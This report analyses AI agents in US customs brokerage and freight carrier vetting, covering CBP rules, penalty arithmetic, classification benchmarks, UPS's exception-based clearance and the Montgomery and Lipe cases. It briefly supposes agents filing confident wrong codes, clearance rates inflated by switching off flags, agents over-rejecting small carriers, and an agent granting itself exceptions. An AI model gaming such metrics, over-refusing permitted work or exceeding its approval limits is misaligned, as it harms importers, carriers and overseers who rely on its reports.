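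The section does not require a licensed broker to read every entry, and UPS already has people review only the exceptions in its automated clearance. A firm must employ enough licensed brokers given the complexity of the work, the similarity of the tasks and other factors, but the section sets no ratio. Similar tasks would normally justify fewer supervisors, but when an agent does them, one bad instruction can cause errors in thousands of entries. A firm that cuts its supervisors should therefore at least review changes to the agent's instructions.

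The reject rate deserves less weight than the others. CBP's filing system can reject an entry because a field is empty, and according to Diaz Trade Law, it is getting a new error code for entries that don't indicate whether the importer has US status. No such check can determine whether a product is a blanket or a garment, so an agent that always chooses a valid but wrong code could have a reject rate of zero.

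Brokers must also use due diligence to check any information they give a client, including advice on duty. A broker who forwards an agent's answer without checking it would struggle to meet that standard. A broker who learns that a client's document contains an error must tell the client promptly, advise on how to correct it and keep a record of the conversation. Auditing an agent's past entries can therefore create much more work for the broker than just fixing the agent.

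Software bought from a vendor is a harder case. If the broker decides what to file and controls the program, the program looks like a tool. If the vendor's staff correct the extracted data before the broker sees it, the vendor looks much more like the data-entry company that CBP ruled against in 2023. The 2026 ruling concerned a platform selling to importers, so it doesn't settle whether a broker's hosted agent is closer to a tool or to that company.

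The regulations also require customs business to take place within US customs territory, and CBP cited this requirement against the foreign platform. It is unclear whether a broker in Chicago may use a model that runs on a server in another country. A cautious broker would keep the processing in the United States until CBP settles the question, since moving it there costs little compared with defending a license.

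### The importer's duty of reasonable care

Importers and their agents must use reasonable care when they classify and value goods. CBP's penalty guidelines, in the eCFR, give the example of an importer who fails to do this by declaring snow skis as water skis. CBP may also treat ignoring one of its binding rulings as a lack of reasonable care. The guidelines contain no exception for a classification code that came from software.

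In practice, it is less clear who checks the code. In Foley & Lardner's *Foley Attorneys Underscore Customs Compliance Challenges for Importers*, the trade lawyer Gregory Husisian argues that people misunderstand the broker's job, which is mainly to speed up the filing. "They're not there to classify your goods," he says. If an importer's AI agent suggests a code, the importer may assume that the broker will check it, while the broker assumes that the importer already has. Their contract should state who approves the code for a new product.

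### What a wrong code can cost

Suppose an importer declares $200,000 of goods at a 5% duty rate when the correct rate is 25%. It pays $10,000 instead of $50,000, so the lost duty is $40,000.

Under section 1592 of the customs laws, the penalty depends on the degree of fault. Negligence is a failure to use reasonable care. Gross negligence requires indifference to the legal duty and either actual knowledge of the relevant facts or wanton disregard for them. The guidelines set a usual penalty range for each, as a multiple of the lost duty.

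| Degree of fault | Multiple of lost duty | Penalty in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 0.5 to 2 | $20,000 to $80,000 |
| Gross negligence | 2.5 to 4 | $100,000 to $160,000 |

The penalty can't exceed the goods' value on the US market, but that limit wouldn't reduce it here. At the maximum penalty for gross negligence, the importer would pay $200,000 on top of its original duty, including the missing $40,000. That total equals the declared value of the goods. Fraud carries higher penalties.

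If the importer brings in the same goods under the same code every month for a year, the lost duty is $480,000 and the maximum penalty for negligence is $960,000. CBP generally doesn't treat an electronic system's unintentional repetition of a clerical error as a pattern of negligence. A clerical error is a slip in arithmetic or copying, such as two digits in the wrong order. The allowance doesn't cover an agent that classifies a blanket as a garment, because that is a mistake of judgment. Even a clerical error can become a violation if the importer fails to fix it after CBP has pointed it out, and many repetitions over a long period can also indicate negligence.

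A negligent or grossly negligent importer that reports its own mistake through a valid prior disclosure pays only the missing duty plus interest. Interest starts at liquidation, when CBP makes its final calculation of the duty, usually about ten months after entry. An importer that discloses the error before liquidation pays no penalty. At a hypothetical 7% interest rate, an importer that disclosed six months after liquidation would pay $1,400 in interest on the $40,000 in missing duty, compared with a possible $80,000 penalty without disclosure.

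Sampling completed entries is worth more than sampling completed freight quotes, because if a reviewer finds a wrong code, the importer can still avoid nearly all of the penalty. To do so, it has to disclose the error before it knows that CBP has opened a formal investigation. Husisian says his practice used to handle one or two prior disclosures a year and now handles dozens, largely because CBP has become better at searching its data.

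Review before filing often pays too. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the code for a new product is wrong, a reviewer would catch 60% of such errors, and CBP would find one in ten of the errors that got through. On a single shipment, at the lowest penalty for negligence, review saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.1 × $20,000 = $60, less than a specialist's $150 fee. Over twelve monthly shipments, it saves $720. These figures exclude the lost duty, which the importer owed anyway. The law requires reasonable care even when review costs more than it saves, so a low chance of being caught doesn't justify skipping it.

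If the agent instead chooses a 25% duty when 5% was due, the importer overpays by $40,000. CBP has little reason to point out the error, so the importer gets the money back only if someone notices in time to claim a refund.

### The November 2026 rule for brokers

Until recently, a broker's financial risk was much smaller than the importer's. CBP could act against the broker's license or impose a penalty of up to $30,000 under section 1641, the licensing law. Newsroom America's *CBP to Require CTPAT Validation for Foreign Importers of Record* (2026) reports that CBP is changing its guidelines so that it can also pursue brokers under section 1592. In the $200,000 example, the most a negligent broker could owe would rise from $30,000 to $80,000.

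CBP published the change on November 6, 2026, in an interim final rule that takes effect on January 5, 2027. EconoTimes' *US Customs sets new requirements for foreign importers of record* (2026) traces the rule to Executive Order 14411, the president's June order on customs enforcement. Mayer Brown (2026) had already described the order's maximum penalties for brokers who fail to check their clients or who represent noncompliant ones as a material increase in liability.

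Most of the rule concerns foreign importers of record. They must either be validated under CTPAT, a CBP security program, or use a validated broker. Validation includes a visit from CBP officers. Before filing for any client, a broker must examine records such as company charters and financial statements to decide whether the client counts as a US importer. The broker must keep those records and, unless it is validated itself, turn away clients that don't qualify.

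If a validated broker files for a foreign party that neither owns nor is buying the goods, the broker must become the importer of record. It then owes the duty and is responsible for the code, so it also owes any extra duty that results from a wrong code, which used to be mainly the client's problem. A broker therefore has good reason to have a licensed person approve these entries before the agent files them, even if it lets the agent file entries for similar goods without approval for established US importers.

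CBP's audit results help explain its interest in brokers. Newsroom America reports that the agency found $1.16 billion in revenue lost from foreign importers between January 2020 and August 2026 and recovered about $35.7 million, or 3%. CBP can collect much more easily from a licensed broker in the United States than from a company abroad with no US assets.

The checks may extend to classification itself. TLR's *Foreign Importers of Record* (2026), a customs broker's notice to its clients, relays CBP's advice that validated brokers should vet a foreign client's product codes, valuations and countries of origin. The notice dates from August, before the rule came out. Brokers can ask to delay compliance until as late as May 6, 2027. The STAT Trade Times' *AfA urges CBP to delay new foreign importer rules* (2026) reports that the Airforwarders Association wants the start postponed until July.

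### How often AI systems choose the right code

For the ATLAS benchmark, published in September 2025, the developers trained an open model, Llama 3.3, on about 18,000 of CBP's published classification rulings and tested it on 200 others. It got all ten digits of the tariff code right in 40% of cases and the first six right in 57.5%. GPT-5, without the special training, got all ten right in 25%.

The trained model made a mistake in 60% of the cases. In 42.5% of the cases, or about seven in ten of those with mistakes, there was an error in the first six digits, which CBP allows unlicensed tools to suggest. A broker who accepted the six-digit answer and checked only the US digits would have missed most of the mistakes.

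ATLAS is probably harder than classifying a normal day's imports, because companies tend to request rulings on goods that are difficult to classify. But it is easier in one way, because a ruling describes the product carefully, while a commercial invoice may list only "parts". The 40% score is based on 200 cases, so its margin of error is about seven percentage points either way.

HSCodeComp, from October 2025, tested AI agents on 632 products from online shopping sites, with the untidy descriptions that sellers write. The agents could search for information and consult the tariff rules. The best one got all ten digits of the code right for 46.8% of products, compared with 95% for human experts. Giving the agents more computing time didn't raise their scores, so their mistakes were probably not careless slips that a second attempt would have fixed.

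Models have improved enormously since these tests, so GPT-5's results are not a sound basis for setting a broker's review rate in December 2026. The experts' score is less outdated, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers catch an agent's errors, because the experts chose codes for themselves. A reviewer usually sees the agent's code first and may accept a plausible one without working through the headings. To measure detection, a broker would need to plant errors, as with freight quotes.

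A broker can test the agent on goods from the broker's own clients. The test should include some products that a licensed broker classified recently, because the model's training data may include older public rulings, and it could reproduce those answers. The broker should also separate the results by type of goods, such as footwear and chemicals.

### Whether the agent's confidence shows which codes to review

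Many brokers will want to have a person review only the codes the agent is unsure about. Suppose two agents each classify 1,000 products and get 100 wrong. Suppose also that, for each agent, a broker reviews the 200 codes with the lowest confidence and catches 60% of the errors among them.

| | Errors among the 200 reviewed | Errors stopped | Errors filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent whose confidence tracks its errors well | 80 | 48 | 52 |
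| Agent whose confidence tracks them poorly | 30 | 18 | 82 |
| Either agent, with 200 codes chosen at random | 20 | 12 | 88 |

The second agent's confidence scores are barely better than chance at predicting which codes are correct, and the broker would learn this only by also reviewing some high-confidence codes. The broker should keep reviewing a random sample of these codes permanently, because a new model or tariff can make previously reliable scores unreliable.

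AI agents are likely to make confident mistakes in customs. If an invoice leaves out the material, an agent may fill in the usual one without flagging any uncertainty. If a duty changed yesterday, an agent with an old tariff table will apply the old rate with the same confidence as last week. In a dispute like the one over the Snuggie, an agent might strongly favor one reading of a heading because most of its training documents used that reading, and a court may later disagree.

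An agent's confidence also doesn't reflect how much a mistake would cost. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of the code for $200,000 of machinery, and the next most likely code has a duty rate 20 percentage points higher. If the second code has a 10% chance of being right, the expected underpayment is $4,000. For a $200,000 shipment of kitchen goods, the agent is only 55% sure, but both candidate codes carry the same rate. A rule based on confidence alone would send the kitchen goods to a broker and file the machinery entry without review.

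A better rule would have the agent name its second-choice code for every product. The agent would then multiply the chance that this code is right by the difference in duty rate between its two choices and by the value the importer expects to bring in over the year. The broker would review the products with the largest results first. A person should also review any product for which only one of the two codes requires an import permit, whatever the duty. The agent's probabilities will be rough, and it may never have considered the right code, so a licensed broker still needs to approve new products before their first entry.

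The broker should see both codes side by side, with the product's specification and the wording of the two headings, so that agreeing with the agent takes some thought. If both codes still look reasonable, the importer can ask CBP for a binding ruling before the goods ship. Once CBP issues the ruling, the agent should use its code for that product and send the case back to a person if the design or the tariff changes.

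## Customs clearance at UPS: people review only the exceptions

UPS is one of the world's largest customs brokers. In September 2025, it had to clear about 112,000 packages a day into the United States, far too many for licensed brokers to check every tariff code. Software cleared most of the packages, and employees worked on the rest.

### Why UPS had so many more entries to file

The de minimis exemption used to let one person import up to $800 of goods a day without paying duty or making a formal customs entry (Thomson Reuters, *De minimis suspension continues*, 2026). Carriers could bring in many of these parcels with just a list of basic shipping details and no tariff code.

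The US government ended the de minimis exemption for goods from China and Hong Kong on May 2, 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *De Minimis Suspension Remains in Place* cites the White House as saying that most exempt parcels came from there. The president suspended the exemption for all countries from August 29. A $20 phone case now needed a tariff code, a value and a country of origin, just like a $2,000 machine part, and someone had to collect the duty on it.

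National postal services were not ready to do that. Fortune (2025) reported that 88 of them had suspended some or all services to the United States. People who would normally have used the post took their parcels to UPS or FedEx instead. UPS therefore had to file entries for the low-value parcels it was already carrying and for new customers who had never filled in a customs form.

The extra work is probably permanent. The Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in early 2026, which put the suspension's legal basis in doubt, but the president renewed the suspension. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Merchandise* (2026) added it to the regulations in June, and a trade court rejected a challenge in August, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump allowed to suspend de minimis exemption, U.S. court rules* (2026). Even if a higher court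 overturns that ruling, Congress has abolished the exemption effective July 1, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *US Trade Developments*.

### Eight times the packages, about the same number of exceptions

UPS's chief executive, Carol Tomé, compared March and September 2025 on a call with investors that October. The first two rows of the table are her figures, from AlphaStreet's *United Parcel Service, inc (UPS) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The other two rows are derived from those figures.

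| Per day | March 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packages needing clearance | 13,000 | 112,000 |
| Share cleared without manual intervention | 21% | 90% |
| Packages cleared without manual intervention | 2,730 | 100,800 |
| Packages needing a person | 10,270 | 11,200 |

The number of packages needing a person rose by only 930 a day, or 9%. At March's rate, about 88,500 packages a day would have needed one in September, and UPS would have had to find nearly eight times as many people within weeks.

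The jump from 21% to 90% probably exaggerates how much the software improved, because the March count left out cheap parcels, which were still exempt then. Even if the software still cleared only 21% of the 13,000 packages a day in September that resembled March's, it could have reached 90% overall by clearing 99% of the other 99,000. That rate is conceivable for cheap goods from large online sellers with complete data. But Tomé said that the September exceptions came largely from inexperienced new customers. If those customers accounted for half of the exceptions, the software would have cleared 57% of the older kind of package, which is still an improvement, but a smaller one than the rise from 21% to 90% suggests.

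The work can grow even when the number of exceptions stays steady. Kate Gutmann, who runs UPS's international business, told investors that employees had to call some senders several times to explain what information was missing. If, hypothetically, the average exception took 10 minutes in March and 30 minutes in September, the daily work would have risen from about 1,700 hours to 5,600. During the quarter, UPS also tried to prevent exceptions by contacting 61,000 customers about the new rules and holding 12 online seminars.

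A small staffing shortfall quickly builds a backlog. If employees could resolve only the 10,270 exceptions a day that arose in March, the backlog would grow by 930 packages a day and reach about 19,500 after three weeks.

### What the agents do, and what stops a package

Tomé said UPS first upgraded its shipping systems to collect the extra data CBP requires, then added AI agents to its brokerage work to streamline formal entries. Mallory Freeman, the company's president of data analytics and generative AI, told Supply Chain Dive (2026) that UPS uses AI and machine learning to check imports against the correct product codes, tariff rules and policies.

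Some of the checking happens before a package reaches the border. A question about what a shirt is made of, for example, is much easier to answer while the seller still has the shirt. UPS's *Proof Over Promises* (2026), a June press release, lists a tool called Export Assure that makes product classifications more accurate and another that handles trade documents electronically.

PYMNTS's headline, *UPS Automates 90% of Daily Customs Clearances With AI Agents* (2026), attributes all of the automated clearances to agents. Tomé credited "technology", which had already cleared a fifth of packages in March, so ordinary software may account for much of the 90%. The case is good evidence that review by exception can handle this volume, but weaker evidence about what language models contribute.

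The executives said packages needed a person mainly because information was missing or because the package contained food, which families were sending to relatives. Software can easily detect an empty field, but it can't detect that a sender wrote "cotton" for a polyester T-shirt unless it can compare the description with something else, such as the seller's web page. The ordinary US duty is 16.5% on a cotton T-shirt and 32% on a polyester one, so the duty charged on a $50 shirt would be $7.75 too low.

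The June release also reports that 97% of UPS shipments clear customs on the first day. This figure measures speed, so it includes packages that an employee had to correct that day and packages that software filed under the wrong code. Gutmann had already reported same-day clearance of up to 97% in October 2025, so there is no sign of improvement since then. The 90% that PYMNTS reported in August 2026 was still Tomé's figure for September 2025.

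### The packages that UPS destroyed

By early October 2025, thousands of packages were stuck, especially at hubs such as Louisville, Kentucky, according to GHY International's *UPS Disposes of U.S.-Bound Packages Over Customs Paperwork Issues* (2025). UPS returned some of the packages it could not clear and disposed of others. The Deep Dive's *UPS Destroying Packages as Trump Tariff Changes Create Customs Backlog* describes customers waiting for engagement rings, diplomas and luxury goods worth tens of thousands of dollars. Some customers saw their package marked as destroyed, then on its way, then destroyed again.

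UPS blamed missing or incomplete information from senders and said it had tried several times to get it. The company told Fox Business that it was working to "bridge the gap of understanding" about the new rules (*UPS may begin disposing of imported packages over customs issues*). It did not tell Supply Chain Dive how many packages were affected.

Missing information is a convincing explanation for the delays, since the rules suddenly required more detailed descriptions and many senders were new to customs. It doesn't explain why UPS had more trouble than FedEx and DHL, as Al Jazeera's *UPS stumbles into holiday season amid shifting trade rules* (2025) found, or why tracking notices contradicted each other, which points to a fault in UPS's records or in how it used them. One of the article's sources was Matthew Wasserbach, a New York customs broker who had seen many UPS shipments get stuck,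 lost or disposed of. His firm helps people whose packages run into problems, so he is well placed to describe the problem but not to estimate how common it was.

Gutmann said the worst of the surge lasted three weeks, after which food and cheap personal parcels went back to the post. That account is incomplete, because Anderson (2025), in *Postal traffic to U.S. plunges 70% for a full 5 weeks*, reported that postal traffic was still down about 70% in October. Some families had probably stopped sending parcels. In an Al Jazeera article from late December, two months after Gutmann gave the 97% figure, Wasserbach was still describing problems from "the last few months".

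Judged by reversibility, disposal is the most consequential decision in the process, whether software or an employee makes it. UPS could correct a wrong tariff code later, but it could not undo the destruction of an engagement ring. A named person should approve each disposal after checking that someone reached the sender or the recipient and that the package in the warehouse matches the record. With 11,200 exceptions a day, this may be feasible only if most of them never reach disposal. If it isn't, UPS could return low-value parcels automatically and require approval only for disposing of expensive ones.

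### What a clearance rate leaves out

Suppose two carriers each clear 90% of their packages, or 100,800 a day, without manual intervention. If one makes mistakes on 0.2% of those packages and the other on 5%, they file about 200 and 5,000 wrong entries a day respectively, yet report the same clearance rate. The second carrier could raise its rate by switching off some of its flags, because more packages would then clear without a person.

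Complaints won't reveal the difference, because a customer who pays too little duty is unlikely to object and one who overpays by $7.75 may not notice. A count of corrections includes only the mistakes that someone has already spotted. The government has five years to pursue a negligent violation, so penalties for entries filed in September 2025 could arrive as late as 2030.

Reviewing every package would cost far too much. If 1% of unflagged T-shirts have the wrong material and a reviewer catches 60% of those errors, review saves less than five cents of duty per shirt. The carrier still needs to know the error rate, which it can estimate by reviewing a small share of the entries.

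### How many unflagged entries to check

The carrier should pick entries at random from those that no rule or model flagged, and have a licensed broker work out the correct entry for each. If *p* is the expected error rate and *E* is the acceptable margin of error, the number of entries needed for 95% confidence is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *E*².

To estimate a 1% error rate to within half a percentage point (*p* = 0.01, *E* = 0.005), UPS would need to check a sample of *n* = 1,522 entries. The total number of entries hardly matters. UPS would need about 1,500 if it drew them all from a single day and 1,522 if it drew them from a year. Spreading the checks over the 22 working days of a month would add about 70 a day to the 11,200 exceptions. At 20 minutes each, they would take roughly 500 hours a month, which is the work of about three full-time brokers.

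| Expected error rate | Sample for ±0.5 points | Sample for ±0.25 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,522 | 6,086 |
| 2% | 3,012 | 12,048 |
| 5% | 7,300 | 29,197 |

If the brokers found 15 errors among the 1,522 entries, the estimated error rate would be 1%. A more exact calculation puts the true rate between about 0.6% and 1.6%. At UPS's September volume, that would mean about 600 to 1,600 wrong entries a day. The formula assumes that the carrier picks each entry separately, so checking whole pallets from a few sellers would give a much less precise estimate.

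The brokers' own mistakes are a bigger problem than the sample size. Brokers should choose a code before seeing the agent's, but even then they will sometimes be wrong. The human experts in the HSCodeComp test were right 95% of the time. If the agent were wrong on 15 of the 1,522 entries, a broker with that accuracy would disagree with it on about 90. Counting every disagreement as the agent's error would give an error rate of about 6% when the true rate is 1%. A second broker therefore has to settle the disagreements without knowing which code came from the agent.

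A carrier can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling expensive goods more heavily. Suppose 10% of unflagged entries are high-value and have an error rate of 5.5%, while the rest have a rate of 0.5%, making the overall rate 1%. A plain random sample of 1,522 entries would include about 152 high-value ones, enough to estimate their error rate to within 3.6 percentage points. If the carrier checks 761 entries from each group instead, that margin shrinks to 1.6 points. The overall estimate stays just as precise, as long as the carrier gives the high-value group 10% of the weight when combining the results.

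The carrier should record the number of errors and what each one cost. When a broker finds an error, the next step is to search for other packages with the same seller and product, because the sample will contain only a few of the entries that share the mistake.

In October 2026, CBP proposed changing the filing requirements for informal entries, a simpler type of customs entry for goods worth up to $2,500, according to NoticeWatch's *Low-Value Shipments* (2026). The comment period closes on December 7. If CBP adopts the change, carriers should check a larger sample in the first few weeks and have extra staff ready for exceptions, because new data requirements filled UPS's warehouses with packages in 2025.

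## Choosing a trucking company: the Supreme Court's Montgomery ruling

When an AI agent offers a load to the wrong trucking company, other drivers on the road can get hurt. Those drivers have no contract with the freight broker, and until recently some federal courts threw out their claims against it. In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC*, decided on May 14, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court let such claims go ahead. The broker in the case was C.H. Robinson, whose AI agents now quote truck prices in about half a minute.

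### The crash and the carrier's record

Shortly after midnight on December 7, 2017, Yosniel Varela-Mojena was hauling plastic pots through Illinois when his truck veered off course and hit Shawn Montgomery's tractor-trailer, which was stopped at the side of the highway. Montgomery lost a leg. Varela-Mojena was driving for a small carrier, Caribe Transport II, and C.H. Robinson had arranged the load.

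Montgomery sued all three. In his 2019 complaint, reprinted in the *Joint Appendix* (2025), he alleged that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) had given Caribe a "conditional" rating and had found problems with its drivers' qualifications, their working hours and the maintenance of its trucks. His *Brief for Petitioner* (2025) adds that Caribe had only nine trucks but at least three reportable crashes between May and September 2017. It also alleges that C.H. Robinson's policy was to refuse carriers with a conditional rating.

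No jury has tested these allegations against C.H. Robinson, because the courts first had to decide whether Montgomery could sue a broker at all.

### What the Court decided

A 1994 federal law preempts, or overrides, state laws related to the prices, routes and services of trucking companies and brokers. It has an exception for states' authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles". C.H. Robinson argued that the exception didn't cover claims against brokers.

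Federal appeals courts disagreed about negligent-hiring claims against brokers. The Sixth and Ninth Circuits allowed them, and the Seventh and Eleventh blocked them. The trial judge let Montgomery's claim proceed in 2021, then ruled against it in 2024 because the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, had decided another case in a broker's favor.

The Supreme Court unanimously sided with Montgomery. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that negligent-hiring law requires reasonable care in choosing a contractor for physically risky work, and that both sides agreed such duties are part of a state's safety authority. She read "with respect to" as "concerns" and concluded that the exception applies because a duty to choose a carrier carefully concerns the trucks that will carry the goods.

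C.H. Robinson's best counterargument was that another part of the law preempts state regulation of brokers' services within a single state and has no safety exception. It would be strange for Congress to allow a lawsuit over a trip from Ohio to Texas but not over one from Dallas to Houston. Barrett conceded that the reason for the difference wasn't obvious, but wrote that it was "better to live with the mystery than to rewrite the statute". Butler Snow's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport* advises brokers to keep using the preemption defense for shipments within one state. Even if the defense works, a broker would be unwise to give its agent looser safety rules for those trips, since the trucks are no less dangerous.

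The Court did not decide whether C.H. Robinson had been negligent, and it did not list the data a broker must check or the records a broker must keep.

### How much vetting is reasonable

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, wrote a concurrence, which doesn't bind lower courts. He thought the case was close. Federal rules require a broker to choose a registered carrier but set no real safety standard for the choice, and he doubted that Congress had meant to leave brokers without one. He expected brokers to win if they act reasonably and use reputable carriers. He also repeated an assurance from Montgomery's own lawyer that a broker will be fine if it is "asking the hard questions of the carrier".

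Kavanaugh thought that the requirement of proximate cause would also protect brokers. The injured person must show that the broker's carelessness was connected closely enough to the injury for the law to hold the broker responsible. If an agent overlooks a carrier's late registration form and a burst tire then causes a crash, the form has little to do with the crash. If the agent overlooks a record of drivers working illegal hours and a driver then falls asleep, the connection is much stronger. Agents should therefore send warnings about driving and maintenance to a person before warnings about paperwork.

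He also admitted that brokers are often poorly placed to judge a carrier's safety and that lawsuits are expensive even for those who win. The insurer Tokio Marine Houston Casualty Company (2026) had filed a brief supporting the brokers.

Law firms quickly issued advice based on the ruling. Crowell & Moring's *Bad Match, Big Consequences* (2026) tells brokers to document their vetting, set a reasonable policy and ask hard questions. Husch Blackwell's *Supreme Court Clears Path for Negligent Hiring Claims Against Transportation Brokers* (2026) presents due diligence as a defense. The advice is sensible, but it is inferred more from the concurrence than from the holding. The Court did not say that any particular set of records would be enough.

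Meeting official standards may not be enough either. In the earlier case *Gilley v. CH Robinson Worldwide, Inc. et al* (2021), a federal judge let a negligent-selection claim go to trial and held that the plaintiffs didn't need to show a breach of a law or industry standard.

### The $604 million Lipe verdict

In July 2026, a Dallas County jury awarded $604 million over a 2021 crash in Mississippi, where a truck run by the carrier Lupus Superior hit stopped traffic. The crash killed the truck driver and three people in other vehicles. C.H. Robinson had arranged the load. The judge has since confirmed the verdict, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*, and C.H. Robinson is appealing.

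Lupus Superior's official record was much better than Caribe's. In its October statement, C.H. Robinson (2026) says the carrier had held a Satisfactory rating, the highest available, since 2014 and had safely delivered nearly 270 C.H. Robinson loads.

The rating supports the broker's case, but the 270 loads add little to it. C.H. Robinson reports one serious accident claim for every 500 million miles driven on its customers' loads. If a typical load travels 500 miles, that is one claim per million loads. An average carrier would then have a 99.97% chance of completing 270 loads without a serious claim, and a carrier ten times as dangerous would have a 99.73% chance, so an agent that treats a few hundred clean deliveries as proof of safety will approve nearly every carrier.

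The plaintiffs presented evidence that federal regulators had issued unsafe-driving alerts about Lupus Superior for more than a year before the crash, according to Overdrive's *C.H. Robinson hammered in $604M watershed broker liability case*. C.H. Robinson denies ignoring any alerts it received. Lockridge (2026), in *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling*, reports that the carrier was over the regulator's intervention threshold in two safety categories. In 2015, Congress barred the agency from publishing such scores. The Transportation Intermediaries Association (TIA), which represents brokers, objects that the jury saw safety data that brokers could not see.

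Much of C.H. Robinson's exposure comes from its relationship with the driver, not from how it chose the carrier. Leffler, in *Lipe v. Lupus Superior, LLC*, reports that the jury assigned 45% of the fault to the driver, 32% to the carrier and 23% to C.H. Robinson, the broker. But the jury also found that the driver was C.H. Robinson's "borrowed employee", which would make the company liable for his share as well. The plaintiffs' lawyers put the total at about 68%, according to Art of Procurement. That is roughly $411 million of the whole award, compared with $139 million for the broker's own share.

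The verdict is therefore weak evidence about how juries will treat carrier selection after Montgomery. *C.H. Robinson loses in $604 million nuclear verdict* (Wolfe, 2026) also reports that the result was not really due to the Supreme Court's ruling. In Gilley, by contrast, the judge found too little evidence of control to let a jury treat the carrier and driver as the broker's agents. *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (Commercial Carrier Journal, 2026) describes how hard it is for brokers to oversee carriers without controlling them. An AI agent that checks a carrier's safety record stays within oversight, but one that calls drivers and tells them when to rest or which road to take gives a plaintiff evidence of control.

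### What an agent should check before it offers a load

The brokers in Montgomery and Lipe chose their carriers in 2017 and 2021, before brokers had agents built on language models. How a court would apply ordinary care to such an agent is an open question, but it's unlikely to accept the need for speed as an excuse for poor vetting. A broker can do the slow part of vetting before any load comes in, and software can look up a carrier's current status in a moment.

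A simple rule would be to reject carriers with bad federal ratings. It would have excluded Caribe, if the allegations are right, but it doesn't help a broker assess unrated carriers, which make up about nine in ten, according to Trucking Dive. The country has more than 780,000 carriers, so roughly 700,000 are unrated. Accepting only carriers with a Satisfactory rating would exclude all of these, and Lipe suggests that it still might not protect the broker.

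For an unrated carrier, the agent has to use evidence that is harder to interpret, such as crashes, roadside inspections, insurance and gaps in its license to operate. Overdrive's *C.H. Robinson named in lawsuit over triple-fatal Harjinder Singh crash* describes a newer lawsuit that relies on a carrier's previous crash and its drivers' citations for unsafe driving. Such counts need context, because three crashes in five months are alarming for a company with nine trucks but unremarkable for one with 9,000. Nearly 90% of carriers have five trucks or fewer, so a single crash may be bad luck and a clean record may mean very little. A person can call the carrier, ask what happened and judge whether the answer makes sense.

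Identity checks can stop a criminal from posing as a real carrier, but a carrier can pass every one and still have a bad crash history, as the safety consultant Rob Carpenter wrote in his newsletter. Carpenter found 28 changes to Lupus Superior's operating authority over 13 years, mostly involuntary revocations followed by reinstatement. That history is a useful warning sign, but many of the driving violations he lists came after the 2021 crash, so a broker could not have used them to avoid it.

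The reviewer should usually examine the carrier rather than each load. Suppose serious claims average $20 million and occur once per million loads, so the expected cost is $20 per load. If a flagged carrier is four times as risky as average, its expected cost is $80 per load. Replacing it with an average carrier that charges $30 more would reduce expected claims by $60 per load, for a net saving of $30 per load, or $8,100 over 270 loads. At $150 each, reviews of flagged carriers would break even if one in 54 led to such a replacement. Repeating an $8 review on all 270 loads would cost $2,160 and add little.

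The agent still needs to check for changes before each load. C.H. Robinson signed its agreement with Caribe in November 2016, about a year before the crash. The three crashes in the lawyers' brief all happened after the signing and before that crash, so even a perfect review at signing would have missed them. If the agent finds a new crash or a lower rating, software outside the agent should block the offer until someone has looked at it. If the safety database is down, the software should treat the carrier as unchecked.

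The table sets Montgomery's allegations beside the records that would answer them. The right-hand column is an inference, since the Court prescribed no records.

| Part of the decision | What Montgomery alleged | What a broker using an agent should record |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data | C.H. Robinson didn't request or review the carrier's federal safety profile | What the agent retrieved, when, and which sources failed to respond |
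| Rule | Company policy barred carriers rated conditional | The wording of the rule that day and its result for this carrier |
| Override | The company hired the carrier anyway | Who allowed the exception, and why |
| Follow-up | The company never checked whether the carrier met the contract's safety terms | The date and result of the latest check |

An agent should never be able to grant itself an exception. The employee who has to find a truck for the load by five o'clock should not be able to grant one either, because the deadline gives that employee a reason to approve it.

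The data may improve. In June, TIA asked the regulator to set a standard for choosing carriers and to publish its list of high-risk ones, according to Overdrive's *Brokers want FMCSA to publish list of 'high risk' motor carriers* (2026). A draft amendment from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) would provide a public statement of whether each carrier meets the requirements to operate. An agent could check either the list or the statement in seconds. Publishing the list would also take away the brokers' best excuse, which is that the warning was secret.

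Until then, many brokers may become more cautious. One source told the Journal of Commerce (2026) that they have "no choice but to hire the cleanest companies possible", even if those are the most expensive. C.H. Robinson cites research suggesting that up to 20% of carriers may lose work because of uncertainty about the standard, not because of poor safety records. The company is campaigning for a national standard, so it has an interest in a high figure. An agent could easily make the problem worse if its developers penalize missing data, because it would then reject thousands of small carriers without anyone having decided to exclude them.

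### Descartes' AuditLog

On June 23, 2026, less than six weeks after the ruling, the logistics software company Descartes (2026) announced AuditLog. It is part of MyCarrierPortal, which brokers and shippers use to vet carriers before giving them work. A Descartes executive cited Montgomery as a reason brokers' vetting was under greater scrutiny.

When a broker decides whether to hire a carrier, AuditLog records the carrier's risk assessment, the steps in the review, any management involvement and the outcome. The broker can later use this record to show what information it had. A carrier's rating may change in the years between hiring and a jury trial, so its current safety profile is poor evidence of what the broker could have known when it hired the carrier.

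The product also lets employees approve or deny a carrier with a written reason, send a doubtful one to a manager and set a date for another review. Repeat reviews help with the Caribe problem, but a broker that reviews a carrier only each January can still miss three crashes that happen by September.

Descartes has not published evidence that AuditLog leads to safer choices or helps brokers in court. The announcement doesn't mention AI agents, and the record it describes covers the decision to accept a carrier, not the later choice of that carrier for a particular load. If a broker's agent picks from a list of approved carriers, the broker would need a second record of that choice, linked to the first. Without it, the broker could show why Caribe was on the list but not why the agent chose it on December 6.

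### When the log helps the other side

A good log helps a broker that vetted carefully. Montgomery alleged that C.H. Robinson did nothing to find out whether Caribe's drivers and trucks met the safety terms in its contract. A broker could answer that allegation directly with a dated record of its checks. Without one, it has to rely on employees' memories of a routine decision that may be nearly a decade old.

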